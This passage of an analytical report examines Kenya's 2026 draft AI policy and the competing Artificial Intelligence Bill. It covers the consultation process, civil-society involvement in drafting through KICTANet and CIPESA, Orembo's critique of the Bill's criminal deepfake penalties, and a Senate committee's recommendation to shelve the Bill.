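The draft would apply to foreign companies whose systems are used in Kenya, but not to private, non-commercial use of AI. Khusoko reports that new systems would have to comply once the supporting regulations took effect. Operators of existing systems would have two years to assess the risks, or three if the system was high-risk. The systems most able to hurt people could therefore run the longest without an assessment, though the extra year may reflect how difficult the assessment is.

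A National AI and Other Emerging Technologies Council would oversee the policy, and a Kenya AI Safety Institute would examine high-risk systems for bias and security before their wide release. The draft places a national steering committee above the council. Ministries, counties, regulators, companies, universities and civil society groups would each carry out part of the work.

The consultation ran from 21 July to 4 August, according to Digital Policy Alert. Two weeks is very short for a policy covering AI, robotics, blockchain and quantum computing. Respondents to a KICTANet survey in 2017 had complained about short deadlines for commenting on government proposals.

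There is no sign that the government had formally adopted the policy by early December 2026. On 10 September, Kimaiyo (2026) reported in *Kenya moves towards AI policy as new report shows growing capabilities* that the ministry's Emmanuel Kata described the policy as still at the "draft validation stage". Kata also said public participation would begin after senior officials approved the draft. This is hard to reconcile with a consultation that had already closed, though he may have meant a further round.

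### Civil society on the inside

Orembo sits on the board of the lead implementing partner and on the committee drafting the policy. The arrangement has a reasonable purpose. Kenya's constitution requires public participation in policy-making, and officials working alone may not know how a rule will affect people outside government. Omondi defended the mixed committee on similar grounds, calling the policy "a collective effort". Githaiga argued that collaboration was necessary for the policy to reflect Kenyans' views.

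The arrangement also leaves KICTANet poorly placed to judge the result as an outsider, as civil society groups usually do, because it influences the draft as an organiser and has at least one board member on the committee. Sitting on the committee also gives members no mandate to speak for the public. Laban Ayiro, vice chancellor of Daystar University, wanted a structured consultation with "the right audience at the table", because people who know nothing about AI would give obvious answers. His approach could produce better technical advice, but it could also exclude people who know little about AI but understand how a wrong automated decision has affected them.

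The most detailed published criticism came from CIPESA, the Kampala organisation that had worked with KICTANet on the 2022 disinformation study and supported the May summit. Kambua (2026) summarises its submission in *CIPESA Urges Kenya to Align and Strengthen Its Draft AI Policy*. CIPESA doubted the proposed council's independence and wanted it to have the power to audit systems, demand information, enforce rules and report directly to Parliament. It also asked for compulsory human rights assessments and clear liability when AI harms someone.

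CIPESA also wanted a place for civil society on the steering committee, the highest decision-making body in the draft. Its request suggests that campaigners could help write the policy and still have no secure role in the main decisions afterwards. Kambua does not criticise KICTANet's or Orembo's part in the process.

CIPESA also complained that the draft promised an AI law without acknowledging the bill already before the Senate. Orembo had raised the same lack of coordination in May, but she blamed the bill for it.

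### Her case against the AI Bill

Karen Nyamu, a nominated senator, sponsored the Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026, which is separate from the ministry's draft policy and had its first reading on 2 April. EY's *Kenya publishes Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026, proposing a formal framework* (2026) explains that the Bill would create an independent AI commissioner to classify systems by risk. Organisations using high-risk systems would have to assess them in advance, arrange human oversight and keep records for at least five years. They would also have to study the effects on jobs where AI was likely to change employment. If Parliament passed the Bill and the ministry also created its council, the duties of the commissioner and the council could easily overlap.

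On 22 May, the day after the summit ended, Tech Policy Press published Orembo's *What Kenya's AI Bill Gets Wrong About Political Expression* (2026). She accepts the need for labels on AI-generated content and notes that the European Union, China and South Korea have similar requirements. She also takes the danger of deepfakes seriously. Kenya votes in 2027, and people have already used fake explicit images to try to silence female politicians and activists.

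She objects to the criminal penalties. Under the Bill, a person who makes or shares a deepfake intended to deceive, defame or incite violence could face a fine of 5 million shillings and two years in prison. The same maximum would apply to someone who deployed a prohibited AI system or failed to carry out a risk assessment. Orembo writes that a government's mass surveillance system and a satirical picture of a politician could therefore "attract the same sentence".

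She contrasts this with the EU's AI Act, which reserves its highest penalties for prohibited uses and imposes fines through administrative authorities. The EU also has lighter labelling rules for obvious satire and art. Orembo asks Kenya to explicitly exempt satire and civic commentary, in line with the constitution's protection of free expression.

A judge would not have to impose the maximum penalty on a satirist, and the requirement of intent should protect some jokes. But even a failed prosecution can frighten other people into silence. Orembo cites the case of David Mokaya, a student charged in 2024 over an AI-generated image of a presidential coffin and acquitted only in early 2026. She also recalls that, during the 2024 protests against a finance bill, young Kenyans built chatbots that explained the bill and gave out legislators' phone numbers. She thinks the new Bill leaves it unclear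 whether such tools would be legal.

Orembo observes that recent arrests show the state can already punish AI disinformation, and she treats the arrests as a warning of what vaguely worded AI offences might allow. But she proposes no change to Kenya's existing laws, which police have used against satire. Stopping the Bill would leave those laws in place, and her proposed exemption applies only to the Bill.

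Orembo would rather "let the policy process lead", with companies, civil society and government working out rules on disinformation together. She says that KICTANet and the ministry were leading that process, and her author biography lists her seat on KICTANet's board. Neither the article nor the biography mentions that she was on the drafting committee. She states that the views are her own, but she was defending a process in which she took part.

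Others also doubted the timing. In April, lawyers at Bowmans had published a note on the Bill titled "Proposed too soon?", which CIPIT cites alongside Orembo's article. At the summit, the former official Bitange Ndemo argued against legislating for technology that regulators do not yet understand, and cited the EU's Act as a warning. Orembo has a higher opinion of the Act and objects mainly to how Kenya has borrowed from it.

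In July, CIPESA was still asking for the draft policy to explicitly recognise deepfakes and disinformation, and for stronger oversight of AI in elections and political advertising. On 4 December, Whitehead (2026) reported in *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy* that a committee had advised the Senate not to proceed with the bill. Orembo had also recommended putting policy before legislation, though there is no evidence that her article influenced the committee. If the Senate agrees and the policy is still a draft in 2027, Kenya will hold its election under the laws that police have already used against people who mocked the president.
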